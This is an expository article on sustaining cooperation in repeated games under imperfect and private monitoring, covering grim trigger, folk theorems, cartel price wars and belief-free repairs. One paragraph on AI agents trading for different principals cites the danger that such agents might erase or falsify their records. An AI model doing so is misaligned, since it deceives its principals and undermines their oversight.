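# Sustaining Conditional Cooperation under Private and Imperfect Monitoring

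## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what each player can see

Conditional cooperation means helping another party for as long as that party helps in return. Game theorists study it with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice in every round and can base their decisions on what happened before. Conditional cooperation is simple when each player sees exactly what the other did, but often neither does. A buyer judges a supplier by goods whose quality varies anyway, and a manager judges an employee's effort by results that depend partly on luck. When each side also sees evidence that the other cannot, the players interact under *private monitoring*. In *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2001) attributed the mathematical difficulty of such games to the players' lack of common information, and listed secret price-cutting, trade in goods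 of uncertain quality and observation errors among their applications.

Secret price-cutting is the classic case. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) asked when firms can enforce an agreement to charge a high price. A firm that secretly undercuts the agreed price earns more than one that honours it, so the agreement lasts only if the other firms can detect the cut. Cheats deny cheating, and buyers invent low offers to test their suppliers, so Stigler concluded that a firm must infer cheating from the customers it loses. But customers also switch sellers for reasons unrelated to price, so policing a cartel is a problem of statistical inference.

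Stigler's arithmetic illustrates how much cheating can go undetected when sales also vary by chance. Suppose ten sellers share 100 customers, each customer returns to the usual seller with probability 0.9, and firms tolerate losses up to about one standard deviation above the average expected from chance. A price-cutter can then raise its sales by 5.4 per cent by taking customers from any one rival without arousing suspicion, or by about 50 per cent by taking them from all nine. If the nine rivals pool their information, the undetected gain falls to about 29 per cent.

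Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, gives a later, simpler version of the story, in which each firm sets a price and observes only its own sales, which depend on everyone's prices and on a random shock to demand. A teaching text, *Session 7 Introduction to Stiglers Theory of Oligopoly* (2016), describes one such seller, who expects ten sales a week if everyone keeps to the agreement. Even when nobody cheats, sales fall below ten in half the weeks, and below eight in about half of those. A hasty accusation could start a price war, so the seller has to wait and average over many weeks. Meanwhile, a rival whose sales happened to hold up sees nothing to investigate. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, identified such differences in what sellers suspect as a serious obstacle to collusion. Real cartels have faced the same shortage of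 information. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that in the markets for lysine and citric acid, each seller typically settled its price with each industrial buyer separately, so neither prices nor sales were public.

### The stage game and its repetition

The temptation to undercut a partner who keeps the bargain is the core of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. This single-round game is the *stage game*, and its payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell, are:

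| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −*l*, 1 + *g* |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1 + *g*, −*l* | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player *g* more than cooperating does if the partner cooperates, and *l* more if the partner defects. Both *g* and *l* are positive, so two self-interested players who meet once will both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

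Fixing two of the payoffs at 1 and 0 only sets the scale. In a familiar textbook version, a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting the partner and 0 for being exploited. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and dividing by 2 gives the same game with *g* = 1 and *l* = 1/2.

The running example uses payoffs equivalent to those in a laboratory experiment from *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015), with *g* = *l* = 5/14, or about 0.357. When *g* and *l* are equal, a player who cooperates gives up *g*, whatever the partner does, and raises the partner's payoff by 1 + *g*. Here the partner gains 3.8 times what the player gives up.

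Repetition introduces the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can represent patience, since a player with a high δ cares almost as much about tomorrow as about today, or the probability that the game continues. Aoyagi and colleagues used the second interpretation and ended each game with probability 0.1 after every round, so that δ = 0.9 and a game lasts ten rounds on average. The uncertain ending matters because if both players knew which round was last, neither would have anything to lose by defecting in it. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) observe in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that constant defection is the only equilibrium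 when the end is fixed and known.

To compare streams of payoffs, theorists use the *average discounted payoff*. If a player receives u₁ in the first round, u₂ in the second and so on, it equals

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ rescales the total to that of a single round, so permanent mutual cooperation is worth 1 and permanent mutual defection is worth 0. At δ = 0.9, a gain in the current round only adds a tenth of its size to the rescaled total.

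### Strategies and equilibrium

A *strategy* for the repeated game gives a player's probability of cooperating after every history the player might have observed. A player who never sees the partner's actions can base this probability only on their own past actions and the evidence they have received.

Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. In a repeated game, this condition is checked only from the first round, so it allows empty threats. A player might threaten a punishment that would hurt the punisher so much that they would rather let the offence go, yet the strategies can still form a Nash equilibrium if the offence never happens. When both players see every past move, *subgame perfect* equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each strategy to remain a best reply to the other after every possible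 history, including histories that would never occur if both players followed their strategies.

Under private monitoring this repair is not enough, because a player's best action depends on what the partner has seen, which the player can only guess. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore made beliefs part of the definition. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of strategies together with each player's beliefs about how the game has gone so far, and every decision must be optimal for the rest of the game given those beliefs. If errors are always possible, every sequence of signals is consistent with the partner's supposed strategy, so Bayes' rule determines what a player should believe after each one. Working out these beliefs is laborious, because if each round yields one of two signals, the partner may have seen any of 1,024 sequences after ten rounds, and a careful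 player has to consider them all.

### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

Suppose for now that each player sees the other's actions perfectly. The bluntest conditional strategy is *grim trigger*: cooperate until the first bad signal, here an actual defection, and then defect forever. If both players adopt it, each averages 1. A player who defects gets 1 + *g* once and 0 in every later round, for an average of (1 − δ)(1 + *g*). Cooperation is worth keeping up when

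1 ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + *g*), or equivalently δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

The threat is also credible. Once both players expect defection forever, a player who cooperates alone loses *l*, so neither has a reason to stop punishing. Grim trigger is therefore subgame perfect whenever the inequality holds.

In the running example the threshold is 5/19, or about 0.26. At δ = 0.9 a defector averages 0.14 and a cooperator averages 1, so impatience is not what makes cooperation hard in this game. In the textbook version, with *g* = 1, the threshold is 1/2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates payoffs below and above that threshold. At δ = 0.4 defection brings a discounted total of 5.67, compared with 5 for cooperation, while at δ = 0.6 cooperation brings 7.5, compared with 6.5 for defection.

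A milder punishment can require more patient players. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action, so a partner gains by alternating between defecting and cooperating unless δ is at least *g*/(1 + *l*). Garrido-Merchán finds a threshold of 2/3 for tit-for-tat in the textbook game. In the running example, the milder and harsher punishments have the same threshold because *g* equals *l*.

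Full cooperation is only one of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. The *folk theorem*, whose basic version game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes the others. Fudenberg and Maskin proved it for subgame perfect equilibrium with discounting. In a two-player game with perfect monitoring, any pair of average payoffs that the players can jointly produce, and that gives each player more than that player can guarantee alone, is the result of some equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. The proof assumes that the players can coordinate using a random event they both see, such as a coin toss.

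In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 0 by always defecting, and a partner who always defects can hold the player to that. Since mutual defection already pays 0, permanent defection is the harshest possible punishment, and a grim-trigger threat can enforce any agreed pattern of play that leaves both players above 0. Some of these patterns are very unfair. In the running example, one player could defect on a cooperating partner in just under 14 of every 19 rounds and average nearly 1.26, leaving the partner with barely more than 0. A sufficiently patient partner would still go along with it, since the alternative is 0. Garrido-Merchán therefore warns that saying two agents "reached an equilibrium" of such a game conveys almost nothing. The folk theorem shows what patience makes possible, but it does not predict which equilibrium players will find.

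### Perfect, public and private monitoring

All of this depends on what the players can observe. Under *perfect monitoring* they see each other's actions. Under *public monitoring* they all see the same noisy signals of those actions. For example, firms may be unable to observe each other's output but all see the same market price. A low price may mean that someone has overproduced or that demand was weak, but every firm knows that the others have seen it too. Under *private monitoring* each player gets a noisy signal that the other does not see, as Stigler's sellers do when they look at their own sales.

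In practice, the last two cases differ in whether the players can coordinate punishment. When a bad signal is public, both players can start and end a punishment together, even if the signal is false. A player who punishes after a private bad signal does so alone, and the partner, who may have seen nothing wrong, cannot tell the punishment from an unprovoked defection. Plain grim trigger no longer works when signals are private.

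In the simplest model of noise, each player receives either a good signal, which suggests that the partner cooperated, or a bad one, which suggests a defection. The *error rate* ε is the probability that the signal shows the opposite of what the partner did. Aoyagi and colleagues set it at 0.1, so the full running example has *g* = *l* = 5/14, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

They also had to keep the payoffs from revealing the partner's action, which a player could infer from receiving the exact amounts in the payoff table. In their imperfect-monitoring games, a player's earnings therefore depended only on the player's own action and the signal. A cooperator earned 46 points after a good signal and 8 after a bad one, and a defector earned 54 or 16. Two cooperators thus earned an average of 0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × 8 = 42.2 points each, and two defectors 19.8. Subtracting 19.8 and dividing by 22.4 converts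 these averages to the 1 and 0 of the stage game. The entries in the payoff table are thus expected values, and players learn nothing from their earnings that they did not already know from the signal.

It remains to say how one player's errors relate to the other's. Signals are *conditionally independent* if, once the actions are given, the errors are unrelated across players. Formally, with a₁ and a₂ for the actions and ω₁ and ω₂ for the signals that players 1 and 2 receive,

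Pr(ω₁, ω₂ | a₁, a₂) = Pr(ω₁ | a₂) × Pr(ω₂ | a₁).

If both players in the running example cooperate, both see good signals with probability 0.81 and both see bad ones with probability 0.01. With probability 0.18, only one sees a bad signal, so the two have different impressions of a round in which both cooperated. A bad signal also doesn't help a player guess what the partner saw, because if both cooperated, the chance that the partner also saw a bad signal is still 0.1. Wolitzky contrasts this with "almost-public" monitoring, where the signals are so highly correlated that a player who sees a bad one can be fairly sure that the other did too. Stigler's market could fit either case. A general slump cuts every seller's sales at once and correlates the errors, whereas losses peculiar to one seller give the others no information about what that seller saw.

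AI agents that act for different principals, the people or organisations they serve, may end up in the position of Stigler's firms. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets such agents complete transactions among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), and Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, describes the prospect of a buyer's agent haggling with a seller's agent over a second-hand bicycle without consulting its owner. An agent that deals repeatedly with another may see only how each transaction turned out, and a late or faulty delivery can come from bad faith or from bad luck. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, a 2026 paper on marketplaces of language-model agents, treats a related problem as a repeated game under imperfect monitoring, in which the platform sees noisy and biased complaints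 instead of the truth. Agents also have weaknesses that established firms mostly lack. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and terminate agents at will, so agents may have no stable reputation to protect. In the model's terms, their δ may be low. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the danger that they might also erase or falsify their records. Whether monitoring is private depends largely on what the designers of a platform let its agents observe. In the repeated games of *CoopEval* (2026), a set of experiments with language-model agents, every agent sees all past actions.

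## Why an unlucky partner looks like a cheater

A player who receives a bad signal has a statistical problem, estimating how likely it is that the partner defected, and a strategic one, deciding whether to punish. Punishing can be the right strategy even when the player is certain the partner is innocent.

### Inferring bad faith from noisy signals

Suppose that 5 per cent of partners always defect, the rest always cooperate, and signals are wrong one time in ten, as in the running example. Out of 1,000 partners, 50 are defectors, and 45 of these produce a bad signal in the first round, but 95 of the 950 cooperators do too. A player who sees a bad signal should therefore put the chance of facing a defector at 45 in 140, or about 32 per cent, which means the partner is still more likely to be a cooperator whose signal was wrong.

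Further bad signals quickly raise the probability that the partner is a defector. By Bayes' rule, each bad signal multiplies the odds of facing a defector by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each good signal divides them by 9. The odds start at 1 to 19, so two bad signals in a row raise them to 81 to 19, a probability of 81 per cent. A third raises the probability to about 97 per cent.

A partner who cheats only occasionally is much harder to catch. If the partner defects at random in one round out of five, 26 per cent of signals are bad (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), compared with 10 per cent for an honest partner. Each bad signal therefore multiplies the odds that the partner is cheating by only 2.6. Yet this cheating lowers the player's average payoff by 0.27 per round, more than a quarter of the value of full cooperation.

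Over ten rounds, the average length of a game in the running example, an honest partner produces one bad signal on average and the occasional cheat 2.6. A player who condemns anyone with two or more bad signals will wrongly condemn 26 per cent of honest partners and clear 22 per cent of the cheats. More rounds help, because the gap between the two expected counts grows in proportion to the number of rounds *n*, while the random variation in each count grows only with the square root of *n*. By the usual normal approximation, reducing both kinds of error to 5 per cent takes

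*n* = [1.645 × (√(0.10 × 0.90) + √(0.26 × 0.74)) / (0.26 − 0.10)]² ≈ 58 rounds,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 per cent in one tail. Only about one game in 400 lasts that long. A review strategy, which collects signals over a block of rounds before reaching a verdict, has little room to work in a relationship this short.

### Punishment without guilt

These calculations assume that some partners are dishonest, but neither player is dishonest in an equilibrium where both cooperate until something goes wrong. Each knows the other's strategy, so the prior probability of a defection is zero, and it stays zero however many times it is multiplied by nine. Wolitzky points out that even a very unlikely observation error is more likely than a defection, which is impossible. Any bad signal that starts a punishment is therefore the result of bad luck.

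The players still cannot ignore a bad signal, because if it had no consequences, a player could defect, gain *g* and lose nothing, and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. So punishment has to follow a bad signal even though both players know that nobody did anything wrong. Defecting produces a bad signal with probability 0.9, compared with 0.1 for cooperating. Before acting, a player tempted to defect weighs the immediate gain against this extra risk of punishment.

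*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) uses this logic to explain price wars. Its model is the earlier example of public monitoring, in which firms see the market price but not one another's output. The firms agree to restrict output and set a *trigger price*. If the price falls below the trigger, then for a fixed number of periods every firm raises its output to the level it would choose in a single-round game, after which they all restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The firms can only restrict output to a level at which these two effects balance, and they may give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter.

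In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out what the others will produce, so each knows that a low price means only that demand was weak. Green and Porter explain that firms still start a price war because, if they overlooked low prices, it would no longer be profitable for each of them to restrict output. Once the price war has begun, no firm can gain by holding back its own output while the others expand theirs.

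In Green and Porter's model, price wars keep the cartel going. Observers had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing, and some concluded that governments had no need to intervene. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. In a numerical example close to Porter's estimates for that industry, each normal week has a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering a price war that lasts ten weeks. Collusion then lasts 40 weeks on average between price wars, and the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing one another for weak demand. A cartel that repeatedly collapsed and re-formed, as in Stigler's account, could produce similar prices for a while, so the pattern alone does not prove that nobody cheated. Green and Porter also acknowledge that few industries meet their assumptions, which include a uniform product and a price that everyone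 sees.

### What public noise costs

The running example shows how large the cost of such mistaken punishment can be. Suppose that the signals in it are public, so that both players see the signal about each of them. Every round then has four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

| | Both signals good | Bad signal about player 1 only | Bad signal about player 2 only | Both signals bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
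| **Both cooperate** | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 9% | 1% | 81% | 9% |

Under grim trigger, both players defect forever after the first round in which either signal is bad. That happens with probability 0.19 in any round, even if both cooperate. The average payoff V therefore satisfies V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − ε)²V, which gives the formula that Aoyagi and colleagues report:

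V = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δε(2 − ε)) = 0.1/0.271 ≈ 0.37.

The players cooperate in fewer than four rounds of a game that lasts ten on average. More patience makes this worse. Grim trigger's payoff is only 0.05 at δ = 0.99 and falls to zero as δ approaches 1, because a false alarm is sure to come eventually and the punishment then lasts for the rest of a very long game.

Grim trigger is also far harsher than it needs to be. In the running example, a defection adds (1 − δ)*g*, or 0.036, to a player's average payoff, but the added risk of permanent punishment lowers it by 0.24. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, describes a milder version called *tolerant grim trigger*. After a bad signal, permanent defection starts only with a small probability, decided by a random event that both players see. In the example, a 6 per cent chance is enough to deter defection, and the average payoff rises to 0.91.

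The players can also punish for certain but for a limited time, as Green and Porter's firms do. In the running example, one round of mutual defection after any bad signal is enough. This is still harsher than necessary, so the payoff is 0.85. The practical advantage of limited punishment is that players return to cooperation afterwards, whereas the rare permanent punishment leaves an unlucky pair with nothing for the rest of the game.

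A simple formula gives the best payoff that any chosen trigger allows. Let *a* be the probability of the trigger when both players cooperate, and *b* its probability when one defects. To deter a defection, the increase in risk, *b* − *a*, times the cost of a punishment must be at least *g*. Cooperators suffer the same punishment with probability *a*, so they lose at least *g* × *a*/(*b* − *a*) per round, and

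V = 1 − *g* × *a*/(*b* − *a*).

When a single bad signal is enough to trigger punishment, *a* = 0.19 and *b* = 0.91, which gives the 0.91 figure for tolerant grim trigger. The discount factor does not appear in the formula because, as Wolitzky explains, more patient players can punish less often but lose more from each punishment, and the two effects cancel out.

The players can reduce the loss by using better evidence and punishing only when both signals are bad. Two bad signals are nine times as likely if either player defects, whereas the probability of at least one bad signal rises less than fivefold. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.09, the loss falls by about half. Because this trigger is rarer, each punishment has to be longer, and at δ = 0.9 seven rounds of mutual defection are enough.

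| Trigger | Punishment | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| At least one bad signal | Defect forever | 0.37 |
| At least one bad signal | Defect for one round | 0.85 |
| At least one bad signal | Defect forever, with probability 6% | 0.91 |
| Two bad signals in the same round | Defect for seven rounds | 0.96 |

Overreacting to noise thus causes most of its damage in this example. Participants in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment seem to have understood this, since the most common cooperative strategies under public monitoring were lenient.

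### Patience and the length of a round

The discount factor can rise because players become more patient (a lower interest rate) or because rounds become shorter. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that these changes have the same effect under perfect monitoring but not under imperfect monitoring. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always expands the possibilities for cooperation, but when the interest rate is small, shortening the rounds or reporting accumulated information sooner reduces them.

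A shorter round yields less information about whether a partner shirked. Wolitzky illustrates this with partners who observe occasional news. Suppose first that the news is bad, such as an accident, and comes more often when someone shirks. The partners can then punish after an accident, which can sustain cooperation even when rounds are very short. Now suppose that the news is good, such as a breakthrough, and comes more often when both work. Almost every short round passes without a breakthrough whether or not anyone shirks, so punishing its absence would hit honest partners nearly as often as shirkers. If the partners always act alike, as they do under joint punishment, they cannot sustain any cooperation when rounds are sufficiently short, however patient they are. Cooperation depends on patience relative to how easily players can detect a defection. *Monitoring versus Discounting in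 Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) expresses this trade-off as a general bound on incentives.

### Solving the game recursively

Calculating what a particular punishment achieves is easy, but knowing whether a more elaborate strategy would do better is harder. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) provides a method for finding out. The method applies most directly to strategies that depend only on the public signals, so that each player always knows what the other is about to do. When such strategies form an equilibrium of the rest of the game after any sequence of signals, theorists call them a *perfect public equilibrium*.

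The method replaces the whole future with a promise. For each public signal *y*, let *w*ᵢ(*y*) be the average payoff that player *i* can expect from the next round on. If the players choose actions *a* today, with current payoff *u*ᵢ(*a*), player *i*'s total is

*v*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*u*ᵢ(*a*) + δ Σ Pr(*y* | *a*) *w*ᵢ(*y*),

where the sum runs over all the possible signals. Given the promises, neither player should gain by choosing a different action today. If both conditions hold, the actions and promises *generate* the payoffs *v*.

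Players must be able to keep the promises they make. Abreu and colleagues therefore look for a set of payoffs that is *self-generating*, meaning that every payoff in the set can be generated by promises from within it. If such a set is bounded, all its payoffs are equilibrium payoffs. Each payoff is generated by actions today and promised payoffs for tomorrow. Those promised payoffs are also in the set, so they can be generated in the same way, and repeating this step gives the players instructions for every possible history. If the set were unbounded, players could justify a payoff today by promising a larger one tomorrow and a still larger one the day after, without ever delivering it.

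Tolerant grim trigger is a small example. Its set contains two values, 0 and 0.906, and the players use a public lottery to choose between them. Mutual defection today and a promise of 0 tomorrow generate 0. Cooperation today is worth 1, and the future is worth 0.895 on average because there is a small chance that it will be 0 and otherwise it is 0.906. Since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.895 = 0.906, these generate 0.906. The example also has what Abreu and colleagues call the "bang-bang" property, which means the players promise only the best or the worst future in the set. This greatly reduces the number of schemes to consider.

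A simple procedure finds every payoff that public strategies can support. It starts with all the game's feasible payoffs, discards any that cannot be generated by promising future payoffs from this set, and repeats the process with what remains. Wolitzky notes that the shrinking sets converge on exactly the payoffs of the perfect public equilibria.

### When signals reveal who deviated

Every punishment so far has hurt both players, and sometimes no other kind is possible. Suppose two partners see only whether their joint project succeeds, and shirking by either one raises the chance of failure by the same amount. If partner 1 had to compensate partner 2 after a failure, partner 1 would work harder, but partner 2 would have a reason to let the project fail. Because a failure is equally strong evidence of shirking by either partner, they can deter shirking only through punishments that reduce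 their combined payoff. Wolitzky shows that perfect public equilibria then fall short of full efficiency no matter how patient the partners are.

In the running example, the players can do better because there is a separate signal about each of them. Suppose they can pay each other money, and a player with a bad signal owes the other *g*/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.45. Defecting raises the chance of owing this fine by 0.8, so the increase in the expected fine cancels the gain of 0.357. Two cooperators each pay a fine in one round out of ten and receive one just as often, so the payments balance out on average and both players earn the full payoff of 1. The threat of permanent defection is more than enough to enforce the payments.

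Without money, the players have to make transfers through future play, for example by letting the partner defect while the accused player cooperates. Starting from full cooperation, one such round lowers the total payoff, because the accused loses 1.36 and the partner gains only 0.36. But if the players start from payoffs slightly below the full-cooperation level of 1, say 0.95 each, they can move to 0.94 and 0.96 without lowering the total. The more patient they are, the smaller the shifts they need, and the closer to 1 they can start.

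*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) turned this idea into a general result. Its central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of public signals as a deviation by the other. The joint project fails this condition because shirking by either partner leads to the same probability of failure. The running example meets it because the second and third rows of the table of signals differ. The standard version, called *pairwise full rank*, requires all three rows to be linearly independent. Under such conditions a folk theorem holds despite the noise, so sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that are better for each than mutual defection. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of the step that links identifying a deviator to transferring payoffs,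 but the step itself was correct, and an *Erratum* gives a new proof.

The theorem requires only that signals distinguish the players' deviations, however weakly. Even with an error rate of 40 per cent, players could come close to full cooperation if δ were near enough to 1. The theorem does not establish how close they can come at a given δ, and at δ = 0.9 noisy signals may still keep payoffs well below the full-cooperation level. The transfers also depend on both players seeing the same signals. If only one player saw the bad signal, the other would not know that compensation was due.

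## Why trigger strategies break down when signals are private, and how mixing can repair them

Suppose the signals in the running example are private, so each player sees only the signal about the partner, and both players use grim trigger. Both cooperate in round 1, and player 1 receives a bad signal. Grim trigger now requires player 1 to defect forever. But player 1 knows the partner cooperated, because grim trigger always begins with cooperation. The partner will also keep cooperating unless they received a false signal about player 1, which has only a 0.1 chance of happening.

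### What punishment costs the punisher

Player 1 can punish by defecting from now on, or continue playing grim trigger as if the signal had been good. The value of each choice depends on whether the partner is still cooperating.

Two permanent defectors get 0. A permanent defector whose partner is still cooperating gets 1 + *g* in the current round. The partner then sees a bad signal with probability 0.9 and stops cooperating, or sees a false good signal with probability 0.1 and keeps cooperating. The defector's average payoff X therefore satisfies X = (1 − δ)(1 + *g*) + δεX, which gives X ≈ 0.149. By the same reasoning, a player who follows grim trigger against a permanent defector gets Y = −(1 − δ)*l*/(1 − δε) ≈ −0.039.

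If both are still cooperating, each gets 1 in the current round. Both see good signals with probability 0.81, and each is the only one to see a bad signal with probability 0.09. Their average payoff Z satisfies

Z = (1 − δ) + δ(0.81Z + 0.09X + 0.09Y),

so Z ≈ 0.402. Player 1's options after the bad signal are therefore worth:

| | Partner still cooperating (probability 0.9) | Partner defecting forever (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
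|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore the signal** | 0.402 | −0.039 | 0.36 |
| **Punish** | 0.149 | 0 | 0.13 |

Ignoring the signal is worth almost three times as much as punishing. As Aoyagi and colleagues explain, a player who responds to a false alarm by defecting will probably give the partner a bad signal too, ending a relationship that was still intact. Punishing would be better for player 1 only if the chance that the partner was still cooperating fell below about 13 per cent.

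The partner can also work out that player 1 will ignore a bad signal in round 1, and so can defect in that round without triggering punishment, adding (1 − δ)*g*, or 0.036, to their average payoff. Grim trigger is therefore not an equilibrium here, because neither player would carry out the punishment meant to deter the other from defecting.

Waiting for more evidence does not solve the problem. Suppose both players agree to cooperate in the first two rounds whatever they see, and to punish only after two bad signals. If player 1 sees two bad signals, player 1 still knows that the partner cooperated twice, and the partner is just as likely to punish next as if player 1 had seen two good signals. Player 1 again has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

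### A theorem for two rounds

Wolitzky isolates the difficulty in a two-round game. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The second round stands for the rest of the relationship. Each player chooses G or B, and both get 3 if they both choose G, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Both (G, G) and (B, B) are equilibria of the second round, so the players can use G as a reward and B as a punishment.

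If the players see each other's actions, they can cooperate in the first round and then choose G, switching to B if either defected. A defector gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. Now suppose that after mutual cooperation each player instead sees an independent private signal, which is good with probability 0.9. A player who sees a bad signal knows that the partner probably saw a good one and will choose G. Choosing G then gives an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while punishing with B gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

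Wolitzky proves that with conditionally independent signals, both players defect in the first round of every *strict* equilibrium, however small the noise. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changed strategy would be worse off, which rules out randomising. Each player therefore knows what the other did in the first round. Given those actions, a player's own signal gives no information about the partner's, so the partner is just as likely to choose G whether the player's signal was good or bad. In a strict equilibrium the player has only one best reply to that probability, and so makes the same choice after either signal. The same holds for the partner, so second-round choices do not depend on the signals. Since defecting in the first round then has no effect on the second, both players defect in the first.

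The cooperative strategies form a strict equilibrium when signals are perfectly accurate, but not if the signals are right only 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Matsushima's generalisation

Matsushima's *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991) had reached a more general conclusion. It presents an infinitely repeated game in which the only "reasonable" equilibrium without randomisation is to repeat the one-shot equilibrium, even if players can monitor each other almost perfectly. In Wolitzky's statement of the theorem, the stage game must have a single equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. The signals must be conditionally independent, and every signal must be possible after every combination of actions. The prisoner's dilemma with independent errors meets these conditions, so its only "reasonable" equilibrium without randomisation is permanent defection.

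The word "reasonable" stands for an assumption called *independence of irrelevant information*. It requires a player to continue in the same way after any two private histories that lead to the same beliefs about what the partner has experienced. The proof then repeats the two-round argument. The signals from round 1 do not change either player's beliefs about the partner's signals, so neither player responds to them, and both defect in round 1. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

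This assumption is natural if a player has one best course of action, because the same beliefs must then lead to the same choice. It is harder to defend if the player is indifferent between two actions, because letting an irrelevant signal decide would not lower the player's payoff. Belief-free strategies use this freedom.

The condition that every signal is always possible matters too. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) studies two firms whose prices are each subject to an independent random shock of limited size. If a firm's price falls outside the range consistent with the cartel agreement, the firm knows that its rival has cheated. The rival does not know that it has been caught, so the firm expands its output in the next period to push the rival's price out of range as well. With this modification, grim trigger can sustain the full cartel output for the same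 discount factors as under perfect monitoring (9/17 or above), provided that the shocks are small enough. Private information alone therefore does not make trigger strategies fail, but they do fail when an innocent partner could have produced the same evidence.

### The loss of a common history

The recursive method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti works because both players learn from each public signal which continuation they have moved to, and that continuation is an equilibrium of a game just like the original.

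With private signals, the players have no such shared instructions. Under grim trigger in the running example, there is an 18 per cent chance after the first round that one player is due to punish and the other to cooperate, and neither knows whether this has happened. Each must best-respond to a probability distribution over the partner's possible continuations, and that distribution depends on the player's own history. The players accumulate private information each round, so the problem they face in round 20 differs from the one in round 1.

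Wolitzky identifies this as the main difficulty of the subject, because no large class of equilibria has the recursive structure of perfect public equilibria. To check a proposed equilibrium, theorists must either track both players' beliefs through every history or find strategies for which beliefs do not matter.

### Contagion in groups

Players can also lack a common history when they see actions exactly. Suppose players are randomly paired each round with partners they cannot identify, and each sees only the actions in their own pair. A victim of defection cannot take revenge on the culprit, whom they would not recognise and may not meet again for a long time.

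Wolitzky reports that Kandori showed in 1992 that patient players can still cooperate by using *contagion strategies*, in which each player cooperates until any partner defects and then defects on everyone. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so one defection spreads to most of a group of 1,000 in little more than ten rounds. A patient player who has seen only cooperation will not defect first, because the collapse of cooperation will eventually hurt them too.

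But a player who has just seen a defection has the same doubts as player 1 in the running example. Most of the group is still cooperating, and defecting in response would speed up the collapse. A patient player may therefore prefer to keep cooperating for a while, which makes the threat of punishment empty. In 1994 Ellison solved this problem by making the punishment milder, for example by letting a random event that everyone sees restart cooperation from time to time. If the penalty is just large enough to deter the first defection, a player who knows that others have already begun to defect has less future cooperation to lose and will join them.

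Noise is also a problem, because under the original contagion strategies one mistaken defection eventually ends cooperation throughout the group. Ellison's milder version can tolerate a small error rate in a group of fixed size, but Wolitzky points out that this result does not hold for large groups with a constant error rate. If each of 1,000 players defects by mistake once every 1,000 rounds, the group makes one mistake per round on average. A few members who always defect are also a serious problem for contagion strategies, and under complete anonymity every other strategy has the same problem.

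Even without artificial noise, contagion has worked poorly in the laboratory. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which randomly rematched groups could not sustain cooperation, even though they were small enough to do so in theory. In later experiments by other researchers, cooperation survived only in very small groups.

### Making a bad signal informative

A bad signal is uninformative in equilibrium because the partner is certain to have cooperated. One repair is to remove that certainty by having players randomize. In the two-round example, suppose each player cooperates in the first round with probability π and defects otherwise. In the second round, a player who cooperated chooses G after a good signal and B after a bad one, and a player who defected always chooses B.

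If signals are almost always right, a cooperator can expect a total of 5 from meeting another cooperator and 0 from meeting a defector, while a defector can expect 4 and 1, respectively. If a partner cooperates with probability π, the two choices are equally good when 5π = 4π + (1 − π), so π = 1/2. Because half of all partners defect, a bad signal is strong evidence of a real defection, so punishing it is the best response.

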